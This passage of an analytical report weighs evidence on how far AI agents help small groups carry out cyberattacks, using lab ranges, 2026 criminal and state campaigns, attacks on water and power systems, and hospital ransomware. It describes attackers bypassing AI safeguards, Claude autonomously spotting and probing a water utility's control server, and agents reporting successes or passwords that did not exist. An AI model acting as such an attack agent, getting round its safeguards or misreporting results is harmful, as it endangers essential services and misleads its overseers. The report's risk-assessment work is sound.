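At *s* = 0.3, the chance of success is 100 per cent if nobody is watching, 46 per cent if half of all failures lead to a shut-out, and 30 per cent if every failure does. An agent that succeeds 3 times in 10 on an undefended range could therefore be almost certain to succeed against a neglected network and likely to fail against a closely watched one.

Agents' ability to attack unfamiliar equipment is harder to judge. Booz Allen's plant was new to the models, but a laboratory can contain only a few of the devices that real plants have collected over decades. The security company Forescout had a researcher work with Claude to adapt a known attack on a related device to one real industrial controller. They succeeded after 8 hours 32 minutes and $535.74 in model fees, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*.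 Claude followed many false leads, and Forescout's researchers had to supply technical context and point it to the flaw. They used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, for the final stage, so a current one might need less help.

TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports that when the researchers in the same experiment tried to take the attack further, they permanently disabled the controller. For a spy or an extortionist, this would be a mistake, because a broken controller alerts the plant and removes something to bargain with. A saboteur might count it as a partial success. Sabin notes that even a failed attack on an industrial system could disrupt an essential service, so attackers' mistakes protect industrial plants less than they protect offices.

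The testers also chose the targets. A real attacker has to find a plant that it can reach and whose failure would serve its purpose. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that in a real intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, Claude identified the industrial gateway as a valuable target but couldn't get in because the passwords were good.

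### A model's score and a person's uplift

All these figures measure what a model did, but measuring uplift requires comparing people. In a simple trial, researchers would randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give one group an AI system, and have both attempt the same range. The uplift is the success rate of the group with AI minus that of the group without it.

None of the studies above is a trial of this kind. AISI did not measure how much the models it tested on Zero Energy could help a human attacker, and Booz Allen and Frenos gave their tasks to models rather than people. Forescout paired a person with a model, but nobody attempted the same job without the model.

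Contests between people and machines do not measure uplift either, because they do not show how much better people do with an AI system than without one. In April 2025 Hack The Box, a company that sells hacking training, set AI teams against 403 human teams. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports that the AI teams solved 19 of 20 challenges and matched the people on the easy ones. People did far better on the final challenges, which had several steps. The models tested are now old.

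A proper trial would take a lot of time. Suppose 5 per cent of beginners could finish a given range alone and 25 per cent could finish it with AI. Researchers would need about 49 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If each person spent 20 hours on the range, the trial would take nearly 2,000 hours in total, and researchers would have to repeat it as models improved.

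When an agent can finish a whole range alone, it is easier to guess how much it would help a beginner. A beginner would have almost no chance of taking over Zero Energy unaided. If the same beginner could run GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off and let it work alone, the success rate would be close to the model's own, so the uplift on that range would be very large. The beginner would still have to get hold of such a model, set up its tools and not interfere. A professional who could eventually have taken over the network anyway would mostly save time and wages.

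## What have small groups already done with AI agents?

In 2026 a hacker in Indonesia who knew little about security broke into several of the country's government web domains by giving an agent instructions that other people had written. Other individuals and small groups have used agents to attack dozens or hundreds of organisations, in one case for about $5,000. They have mostly used known techniques against weakly defended targets, and no published case shows a small group running an operation at OC4.

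### CrowdStrike's four intruders

CrowdStrike, an American security company, described the Indonesian and three other intruders in a report on October 21, 2026. All four were active between May and August, used Anthropic's Claude models, and bypassed the safeguards of commercial AI systems. The table combines two accounts of the report, one from kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер* and one from the Japanese outlet Mynavi News.

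| Intruder | How the agents worked | Targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish and English speaker | One agent chose each step from a prepared plan and another carried it out | At least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina | Stole login details, and medical records from at least one organisation |
| Probably a Chinese speaker | Two systems, one of which let Claude act almost alone | More than 20 targets, including companies in Brazil and the United States | Broke into government bodies in two countries |
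| Indonesian with limited security knowledge | Claude followed 819 ready-made instruction files from public collections | Indonesian government domains and private companies | Broke into several government domains and some companies |
| Russian-speaking group | One command started a seven-stage plan and left the choice of methods to Claude | Software and data-centre companies in Russia, Kyrgyzstan and the United States | Stole data about corporate clients from an American maker of customer-management software, and broke into a government domain |

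Security companies use "threat actor" for one person or a team, so only the Russian speakers are clearly a group. The two accounts also differ on Argentina. Mynavi News reports that the intruder got into at least 15 healthcare organisations, but kv.by reports only that the intruder attacked that many.

The Indonesian case comes closer than any other public case to showing that AI made a novice more capable. He did not write the instructions, and during the attacks he mainly pushed the model now and then to keep trying. But nobody knows what he could have done without Claude. Beginners were breaking into badly maintained government websites with other people's programs long before language models existed, and CrowdStrike's finding does not show how well these domains were protected.

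Two of the four intruders had built elaborate software around the model. The other two used simple software and still broke into "numerous organizations", according to Geller's *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (2026). CrowdStrike concluded that the main limit on such a campaign is the budget for tokens, not the difficulty of the engineering. Google's analysts had come to a similar view in September, naming the cost of the best models and of computing as one of the main barriers for attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). If they are right, money matters more to a small group than it used to, because the group can now buy abilities that once took training.

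### The seven suspects in South Korea

On October 26, the Seoul Metropolitan Police Agency announced that it had arrested seven people suspected of using generative AI to hack about 90 organisations since September 2025. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* reports that the victims included hospitals, golf courses, universities and subsidiaries of large conglomerates, and that the group allegedly took 8.2 million records.

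Police suspect a cybercrime ring of using AI tools against 60 of its targets, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). The alleged ringleader, 32, had no degree in computing, but he had worked as a penetration tester and taught himself more from blogs and YouTube.

Police say he began using AI heavily in August. If all 60 of those attacks came between the start of August and his arrest on October 15, the group went from about three victims a month to about 24. This comparison is crude, and the true increase was probably smaller, since the group may have used AI on some targets earlier. Even so, AI seems to have let someone who already knew how to hack attack many more targets.

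The group's income did not grow in the same way. It demanded a total of 360 million won ($272,000) from 38 organisations not to publish their data. Cybernews' *South Korea hackers net $226 from extortion attempt* relays a report by the broadcaster SBS that only one organisation paid, and it paid 300,000 won. That is about $32 each if split equally among seven people.

Agents had made it cheaper to steal data, but they had not made the victims more willing to pay. The group needed extra people to collect the money, and an accomplice advertised on Telegram for callers who would ring the victims' employees and press them to pay. This is some evidence against the loop in which agents earn the money for more agents, although a gang that locked its victims' files might have collected more.

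AI did not protect the suspects from the police either. The investigation began in June with one victim's complaint. Officers used their own AI system to go through the logs, caught six suspects between July and September, and then arrested the ringleader.

On October 7, while the ringleader was still free, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described a campaign that had taken data from South Korean financial institutions. The campaign used ARTEX, a free Chinese-language program that uses AI agents for penetration testing. It is probably the same campaign as the series of bank breaches that began to come to light on October 1, because investigators also found traces of ARTEX on a server linked to those breaches.

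The seven suspects are probably not behind the bank attacks. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the bank attackers were thought to be overseas. Police did not list banks among the kinds of victim in the suspects' case. Six of the seven had also been caught by the end of September. The Korea Times' coverage of the arrests mentioned the attacks on financial institutions separately and drew no link.

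### One operator and about $5,000

The best cost figures come from a Chinese-speaking hacker who left a control panel open to the internet. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents. He found about two dozen that criminals were using and watched some of the attacks as they happened. Reuters reviewed the records of this hacker's activity and identified some of the victims. NDTV carried the Reuters story as *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*.

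Starting on September 25, the hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mainly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. They got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. The hacker's instructions totaled fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 of tokens, or a little under $50 for each company breached. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* cautions that this figure is an estimate rather than an actual bill, and that it is hard to tell which models the agents ran on.

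About one attempt in twelve succeeded. Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* gives a typical success rate of around 10 per cent for the AI hacking tools that NorForge followed. At about $4 an attempt, the failures hardly mattered to an attacker willing to break into any shop. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Information Age that the wider reach of automated attacks in general would probably make up for their lower success rates. Wider reach would not help a group that had to get into one particular hospital.

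The campaign also shows how cheap the labour has become. Successful break-ins typically took about 23 hours. If the failed attempts took as long, the agents worked for about 27,600 hours, or 14 years of full-time work. RAND's OC3 operation involves five person-years and a budget of up to $1 million, so the hacker would have got more hours of work for about half a per cent of the money. An hour of an agent's probing is worth less than an hour of an experienced professional's, but the work was very cheap even after allowing for a large difference.

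Some of the agents' work was skilled. In one case they found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they looked for related systems and got in through a subtle flaw in one. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly 30 years, said it was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning not the work of a beginner using other people's programs.

Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, if any. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the intruder had reached only a separate site with product-support information. Cummins was investigating a report about a site run by an outside supplier, and Deere had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. According to TechRadar, the aim was lasting access to shops' payment systems, which the hacker could use to steal money later.

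Another Cairn user used agents to steal a collection of credit-card data, and a third told agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. Realtid also mentions an earlier finding by Gambit Security that a Chinese-speaking hacker used agents against up to 100 companies in five days.

### Google's report of attacks without a human step

On November 16, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that it had found a fully autonomous system being used to attack real targets. In September, Google's analysts had written that they had not yet seen attackers do this. The system, called exploit_agent, was on a server that its operator had left exposed. It analyzes newly released patches to identify the flaws they repair, then writes and launches attacks on those flaws without a person approving the steps.

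Google's phrase "without a human in the loop" covers only the steps from finding a flaw to attacking it. A person still had to build the system, connect it to several AI models and put it to use. Help Net Security reported that a settings file contained comments in Russian, including one describing the project as a "pilot". The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

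The server also held stolen data, which suggests that the operator had real victims. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google has not shown that exploit_agent's attacks obtained the data, or disclosed how many organisations were affected. Google also did not name the operator, who could be one person or part of a large gang. The report is good evidence that somebody has automated these steps, but it gives no success rate to compare with Fagerland's.

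The speed of such attacks matters even when a person is involved. In late August, two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, became known. OKdiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* reports that researchers had working AI-written exploits within a day. Four days later, an attacker who had probably also used AI was targeting hundreds of organisations. A school or clinic that installs updates once a month would probably not have installed the fix in time, even against an attacker of ordinary skill.

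### How states have used the same kind of agents

Anthropic disclosed the first well-known case in November 2025. In mid-September it had noticed someone using Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* (2025) reports that the group relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools.

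Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a cyberattack campaign by China-backed hackers. People approved the move from looking at a target to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what data to take. Claude also made mistakes that a supervisor had to catch, such as reporting passwords that did not exist. Anthropic still warned that small groups with few resources might soon manage attacks that had once required a state, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025). Anthropic based this prediction on a state-backed campaign and had not seen a small group do the same.

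The Vanguard USA (2026) summarises CrowdStrike's October 29 report on a much larger campaign by Vapor Panda, a group that CrowdStrike links to China. Starting on October 17, the group used ARTEX, running mainly on the Chinese model DeepSeek, against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. All the activity CrowdStrike described came from a single ARTEX control server over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, telephone companies, and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear technology.

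A human operator directed the agents in Chinese throughout. Adam Meyers, a senior vice-president at CrowdStrike, told CyberScoop that a person at a keyboard used to enter up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could enter more than 1,500. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the prices Google found in underground markets, those tokens would cost $140 to $35,000, which a small group could afford for at least a few targets.

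These figures allow a rough check on the earlier calculation of how far agents can shrink a team. If agents do 80 to 90 per cent of the work, as Anthropic estimated in 2025, and do it 38 times as fast, going by Meyers's numbers, the whole operation runs 4.5 to 8 times as fast. About 12 to 22 people could then do the work of 100. Both inputs are generous, because Anthropic counted only tactical work and an agent may enter many commands where a skilled person would need one.

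Vapor Panda ran its agents with ARTEX, a tool that anyone can download for free. The FBI warned on November 13 that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Vapor Panda stood out because it had advantages that a small group cannot get by downloading the tool. It has been spying on governments and energy companies since 2021, it had its own hidden program to install on the machines it broke into, and it knew which ministries it wanted to target.

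### Does any case reach OC4?

None of the small groups comes close to a state's resources. The hacker behind the $5,000 campaign almost exactly fits RAND's definition of OC2, which is one person working for several weeks with less than $10,000. The South Korean group had seven members and lasted more than a year, but only the ringleader is known to have had professional experience, so the group falls short of OC3, which assumes ten experienced people.

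RAND's levels describe an attacker's resources, though, and the worry about agents is that attackers will achieve more than their resources would suggest. A fairer test is whether a small group has achieved something that would normally take a hundred people and a year, such as breaking into a well-defended target chosen in advance, staying there unnoticed for months, or using a series of flaws that nobody else knew about. None of these cases shows a small group doing any of those things.

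The Russian speakers' theft from the American software company is perhaps the most serious result, because one break-in exposed the data of many other businesses. But criminals have carried out similar thefts without AI. Some targets also stopped the agents with ordinary precautions, such as good passwords at the water utility in Monterrey.

Vapor Panda comes closest to OC4, given its targets. But CrowdStrike has not said how many people or how much money the campaign took, and 11 days is a short time in espionage. CrowdStrike judged that about 140 organisations had been compromised, in some cases only with moderate confidence, but it confirmed that the intruders took further action inside only nine of them.

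The small groups' results are therefore strong evidence for the modest version of the claim, that more people can carry out attacks and do so faster. They support the strong version mainly on the number of targets. A single hacker's agents got into more than 100 companies in less than a month, while a state-linked group with many more advantages got into about 140 organisations in 11 days. But the victims were very different, and an online shop is usually much easier to break into than a foreign ministry.

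### How far to trust these accounts

Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection against these attacks. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announced the discovery of exploit_agent together with Google's own AI defence product. The title is a large claim to base on a system that its owner called a pilot. CrowdStrike has a similar commercial interest, and Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign advertised Claude's capabilities while admitting that spies had misused it. These interests are a reason to give more weight to the companies' counts than to their descriptions, and to value sources with less to sell, such as the South Korean police and the FBI. They don't mean that the companies invented their findings.

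A bigger problem is that researchers found CrowdStrike's four intruders, the hacker whom Fagerland watched and the owner of exploit_agent because they had all left files or control panels open to the internet. People who make that mistake are probably less careful than the average attacker and may be less skilled. A small group that could run an OC4 operation would be much less likely to leave its server open. RAND also found that most state-backed intruders stay hidden for years, so an operation begun in 2026 might not come to light until later. The lack of a known OC4 case is therefore only weak evidence that no small group has carried out such an operation.

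One advantage of exposed servers as evidence is that they include failed attempts. Victims' reports and criminals' boasts describe successes, but Fagerland could also see the 1,100 or so attempts that had failed by then. His count of successes is less certain because it depends at least partly on what the agents recorded, and agents sometimes report successes they have not had, as Claude did with the passwords in 2025. Only a handful of the companies have publicly acknowledged an intrusion.

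Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work is the hardest claim to check. Anthropic based it on the volume, speed and pattern of requests to Claude. These can show how little people typed between requests, but not how much work they did away from Claude. No outside body has published a check of the estimate.

Attribution is uncertain too. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* noted that independent agencies had not confirmed China's role, and that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegation "unfounded speculation". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, praised Anthropic's openness but asked how it had identified the group and which organisations had been attacked. If no state backed the attackers, the campaign would be evidence about criminals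 rather than spies.

CrowdStrike observed about 45 agent-run attacks in September 2026 and had counted 126 in October when it spoke to CyberScoop late that month. Some of that rise is probably real, since anyone can easily get ARTEX and Cairn. But analysts had also just learned what traces these programs leave, so they were probably catching attacks they would have missed before.

### CrowdStrike's forecast for the next 12 months

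In its October report, CrowdStrike judges with moderate confidence that agents may be turning basic intrusions into a commodity that anyone can buy cheaply. The company considers it almost certain that agent-run intrusions will become more common and more sophisticated. It forecasts that in the 12 months to October 2027, attackers with little skill could run campaigns on the scale of those run by organised criminal groups or state-linked hackers.

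Press accounts differ on how firm that last forecast is. Mynavi News presents it as a possibility and applies the moderate confidence to the judgement about commodity intrusions, not to the forecast. Geller's article describes low-skilled hackers as "likely to become a lot more dangerous", and kv.by reports that they will be able to match the larger groups in both effectiveness and scale.

If scale means the number of organisations breached, the $5,000 campaign had nearly fulfilled the forecast by the time CrowdStrike published it. The hacker's skill level is unknown, however. Matching a state-backed group in effectiveness would be a much bigger change.

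OKdiario reports that Google's analysts expect attacks with almost no human involvement within one to three months of their November report, or by mid-February 2027.

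## Could a small group use AI to disrupt power or water?

A small group could probably interrupt the water supply of one small utility for a few hours, and might not need AI to do it. Causing a regional blackout is much harder, and so far only a state has done it. No cyberattack is known to have caused a long national blackout. The small groups caught using agents in 2026 sought data and money, and none is known to have stopped a pump or cut off electricity.

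### From the office network to the pumps

Much of a utility's operational technology (OT) consists of programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small computers that read a sensor and then open a valve or start a motor. A PLC runs its own program even when the office network is down, so an intruder who can read all of the company's email may not have stopped any equipment.

Many utilities keep the office network separate from the OT network, with few connections between them, though the separation is weaker than it was. Hammer, a blogger who has gone through the official record on American utilities, describes operators who check the plant from home and suppliers who log in from another state. Each connection saves labour but gives an intruder another possible way into the OT network.

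Differences in equipment between sites also make attacks harder, but this protection is fading because operators in different industries now tend to rely on the same technology. Robert Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, said in November 2026 that from the 1980s until about 2021, infrastructure varied so much between countries and industries that attackers had to build each physically destructive attack for its target. A substation in Washington and one in Tokyo, for example, had different equipment and ways of communicating, according to HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも 元米軍のセキュリティ専門家が警鐘*.

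An intruder who reaches the controls still has to get past safety devices. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the control-room screen shows, and a protective relay trips a breaker when it senses an electrical fault. A hacker can't reprogram a spring-loaded valve, but many relays are computers that a capable attacker might tamper with.

Staff can also drive to the site and run it by hand. This rarely prevents a disruption, but it limits how long one lasts. The remote connections that Hammer describes let two people run a plant that used to need six, which presumably leaves fewer people to respond in an emergency.

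An attack on a company's office computers can still stop a service if the operator decides to shut it down. In February 2020, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described a ransomware attack that spread from a gas company's office into its control network and scrambled the screens that staff watch. The PLCs kept working and the company never lost control, but it closed the pipeline for about two days because staff couldn't see what was happening. Colonial Pipeline also closed its line as a precaution in 2021, after criminals hit its business systems. An extortion gang can therefore sometimes stop a service without knowing how its equipment works, though it can't be sure the operator will shut down.

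### What Russia achieved in Ukraine

In December 2015, Russian operators remotely opened breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies. About 230,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, according to figures Hammer takes from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. The attackers had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. Crews restored power by closing the breakers by hand at the substations. In December 2016, a second attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour.

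Nobody has published a count of the people involved in the two blackouts. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over a series of attacks that included both. Others probably helped, but six people would count as a small group under this argument's definition. Their position set them apart more than their number did, since they had salaries, months to study their targets, and a government that would not arrest them.

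Hammer calls these the only confirmed cases of a cyberattack cutting off power. The security company Mandiant has since attributed a third Ukrainian outage, in October 2022, to the same Russian unit. That outage coincided with missile strikes, and missiles and drones have done far more damage to Ukraine's power system than hacking has. If Russia still needs missiles to cause lasting outages after years of hacking this one grid, a small group is unlikely to cause them with software alone.

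### The intrusion at Monterrey's water utility

The best-documented attempt to reach a utility's controls with AI took place in Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into 11 government organisations and greater Monterrey's water and drainage utility, according to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's material in late February and asked Dragos to help with the part about the utility.

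Dragos' *AI in the Breach* (May 6, 2026) draws on more than 350 items, most of them AI-written attack programs. Claude did most of the technical work. It planned the intrusion, wrote tools and revised them when they failed. OpenAI's GPT models processed the data the attacker collected and wrote up the results in Spanish.

The main program Claude wrote had 17,000 lines in 49 modules, all based on publicly known techniques. Another program, for controlling compromised machines remotely, went from basic to professional in two days. Dragos estimates that AI cut the time needed to write the tools from days or weeks to hours.

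The attacker got into the utility's IT systems in January and told Claude to gather information about the office network. Claude found a server that linked the office to the industrial equipment. Without being asked to look for control systems, it identified what the server was for, rated it a valuable target, read the manufacturer's documents and tried to guess the password. Every attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever reached the controls.

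The attacker had no earlier plan to target OT and showed no real knowledge of it. That lack of knowledge used to protect utilities, because a data thief might not recognise the server. With Claude's help, the attacker recognised it within hours. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), from the American water sector's information-sharing body, concludes that AI is increasing the number of people who can target OT.

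But recognising a control system is much easier than disrupting the process it controls. Claude never reached the plant, so the case doesn't show whether it could have stopped a pump. Dragos wrote that current models added no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, and that it had not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. Dragos sells protection for such systems and would gain from a more alarming conclusion, which makes this one more credible. Its assessment dates from May, though, five months before the Booz Allen and Frenos tests suggested that newer models could do more, at least in a laboratory.

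### The disruptions of July 2026

NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that in late July 2026, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. The town's roughly 1,700 residents drew on a storage tank while workers took manual control and restored the flow within a couple of hours.

Braham was one of about 30 water systems that hackers targeted in Minnesota. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a July 30 notice, says utilities in at least seven states had reported attacks, with effects including flooding and loss of pressure. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* later raised the count. The largest utility known to have been hit, in Clayton County, Georgia, serves 300,000 customers. It lost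 pressure and told people to boil their water, but restored service within hours.

Officials reported no contamination, although Minnesota police judged in a memo that the hackers probably wanted to contaminate the water by lowering the pressure. Water utilities have no federal duty to report an attack, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, so the true number of victims may be higher.

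The attacks were unusually widespread but did not require unusual skill. Lee told NPR that he couldn't recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states* (Lyngaas, 2026) notes that "the hacks are not complicated". The utilities had left PLCs reachable from the internet, so the attackers did not have to go through an office network first. A colleague of Lee's told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that such utilities were "very low-hanging fruit".

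In the same month, an attack shut down a small British gas-fired power plant for four days. Michael Shanks, an energy minister, confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator", according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). The attack did not affect the wider power supply. A government source quoted in Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* called the site "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity".

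Press reports link the British and American attacks to Iran. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* considers Iran the likely culprit for the water attacks and notes that CyberAv3ngers, a group believed to have ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, has claimed responsibility. Such groups sometimes exaggerate, and the US government had not formally attributed the attacks by August. If a state was responsible, the attacks are not examples of small groups acting alone, but the methods were simple enough that a small group could probably have used them.

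### Was AI involved?

Nobody has publicly attributed any of these disruptions to AI, as Help Net Security pointed out in October, but the attackers may still have used it. A PLC may show that somebody changed its settings, but not whether a person or a model wrote the program that changed them.

The clearest official evidence of AI in attacks on industrial equipment is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, a joint advisory (AA26-231A) that the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published on August 19, 2026. It describes unidentified attackers who used AI to write attack programs for these widely used programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and disguised the programs as monitoring software. They mainly targeted American sites in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial property.

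The five agencies believe the attackers were studying sites and preparing to disrupt them later, and report no physical damage from these programs. The agencies call the use of AI an evolution in attackers' capabilities that is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required". In *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026), an expert at the security company Nozomi Networks says attackers once had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it.

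The advisory is only weakly connected to the attacks on water utilities, although Sabin's article links them. When the FBI and EPA issued their July notice, the FBI had seen the disruptions only on another manufacturer's PLCs. The advisory shows that somebody was using AI to prepare attacks on industrial equipment, but it doesn't show that AI stopped the pump in Braham.

Brian Proctor, who heads Frenos, is more pessimistic. He told Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, that the activity was the first half of an operation to cause physical effects, and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". That seems right for a small utility whose PLCs are exposed to the internet. It is less convincing for an electricity grid, where attackers would also have to get past safety devices and keep ahead of the repair crews.

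More evidence that the suspected attackers used AI emerged in December, when the Hebrew edition of Ynet (2026) relayed an Axios report that CyberAv3ngers was building AI models into its attack systems. Researchers had found possible links between the group's tools and servers running Claude, but had not proved that Claude was used in any attack.

Ynet also describes an October attack on more than 700 French businesses, attributed to the Revolutionary Guard, that shut down refrigeration, spoiled food and caused fires. One Israeli expert thought AI had helped the attackers learn quickly how to disrupt industrial cooling. The security company Claroty tested this by using AI to reproduce about six months of research on such systems in 28 minutes. Repeating research is easier than original research because it's already known that there is something to find. Still, the French case weakens the old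 assumption that attackers can't physically damage hundreds of sites at once.

### Has a cyberattack blacked out the US grid?

Hammer says that no cyberattack ever has, and nothing in the public record up to late 2026 contradicts him. Officials also ruled out hacking as the cause of a series of American outages that year, which affected banks, government networks and air travel. Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, blamed the outages on maintenance and technical changes.

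The statement covers the effects of attacks, not whether attackers gained access. Hammer also cites an official finding that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had been inside American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt services in a crisis. The clean record may therefore reflect restraint as well as good defences. A group that wants a blackout for its own sake would not show the same restraint, but it would first have to gain access.

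### Three sizes of disruption

A rough measure of harm is the number of people who lost service multiplied by the hours they went without it. The figures below are upper limits because not everyone was cut off for the whole outage.

| Event | People or customers | Hours | Person-hours or customer-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braham's water, July 2026 | 1,700 | 2 | 3,400 |
| Ukraine's blackout, December 2015 | 230,000 | 6 | 1.4 million |
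| A hypothetical week-long blackout | 100 million | 168 | 16.8 billion |

The last row is a scenario from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, with an estimated loss of $100 billion. Snyder relays it in *Time To Get Prepared?*, a blog post that plays up the danger. The scenario includes no estimate of how likely such a loss is.

Ukraine's blackout, a regional outage of a few hours, was about 400 times the size of Braham's stoppage, a nuisance in one town. The scenario, a long national blackout, is about 12,000 times the size of Ukraine's. Even counting two or three people per Ukrainian customer, Ukraine's blackout was much closer in size to Braham's stoppage than to the scenario.

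Causing a nuisance at one small utility has never required much skill, and neither of two attacks on US water systems needed a modern AI agent. In 2023, hackers linked to Iran compromised at least 75 programmable logic controllers (PLCs) of one make in the United States, and operators at Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, had to run a pumping station by hand. In January 2024, a group linked to Russian military intelligence made a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflow for 30 to 45 minutes.

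The remaining difficulty was mainly learning how unfamiliar equipment works, and AI removes most of that difficulty. The main limit is now motive, and stopping a town's water for an afternoon earns an attacker little money. The harm at each site is also small. Axios' *Cyberattacks against U.S. water supply inspire policymakers, system operators* (2023) reports that 93 per cent of America's 150,000 water systems serve fewer than 3,000 people each. An attacker would have to hit more than 330 of these systems to affect a million people.

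A regional outage requires success at many chosen sites at about the same time. Suppose a region loses power only if an attacker disables at least 10 of 12 substations on one evening, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability *s*. The chance of a blackout is about 2 per cent at *s* = 0.5 and 89 per cent at *s* = 0.9. An attacker who only needs to disable any one of the 12 has a 72 per cent chance of success even at *s* = 0.1. The numbers are invented, but they show why automated attacks on whatever happens to be exposed are weak evidence of an ability to black out a region.

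AI could raise *s* by doing the slow work of understanding each site, and it could work on all 12 at once. The attempts also might not be independent. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims in July had similar networks set up by outside firms, which might let an attacker repeat one success elsewhere. AI therefore loosens this constraint but doesn't remove it. The attacker still has to get into well-guarded networks and stay there unnoticed until everything is ready. American power companies have to meet compulsory OT security standards, which Lee credits with improving protection. A wave of small water stoppages across a region is more plausible than a regional blackout.

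The main obstacle to causing a long national blackout is keeping the power off. An attacker would have to destroy equipment that takes weeks to replace, or keep undoing the crews' repairs. The American grid is divided into several large regions, so one successful attack would not black out the whole country. Agents can send commands much faster than people, but engineers can still disconnect a substation's remote controls and close its breakers by hand. No test or real case shows that AI would let an attacker keep a country's power off for long, and no state is known to have done so by hacking alone.

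AI could still make a long blackout more likely if agents learned to hide in many utilities' systems at once and damage machinery. How long the power stayed off would depend on spare equipment and on people who know how to run a plant without its computers. The FBI and EPA urge utilities to practise manual operation, which works equally well whether a person or an agent is behind the attack.

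## What would AI-aided attackers change for hospitals?

Criminals were shutting down hospitals years before AI agents existed. In 2016, ransomware closed Hollywood Presbyterian, an American hospital, for ten days, and the hospital paid $17,000 in bitcoin, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*. Attacking a hospital has never required a state's capabilities, as causing a regional blackout so far has. AI agents could change how often these attacks happen and how many hospitals they reach.

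Ransomware attacks on American healthcare organisations were already increasing without AI-aided attackers. Neprash, McGlave and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals*, counted 374 attacks from 2016 to 2021, with the yearly number more than doubling over that time.

### Ireland, Change Healthcare and Synnovis

On May 14, 2021, a Russian-speaking gang called Conti encrypted files across Ireland's public health service. The service took all its computers offline, and hospitals went back to paper, cancelled many outpatient appointments and interrupted radiotherapy. The gang demanded about $20 million. The government refused to pay, but the gang handed over the decryption key for free within a week. Recovery still took about four months, and the attack cost roughly €100 million.

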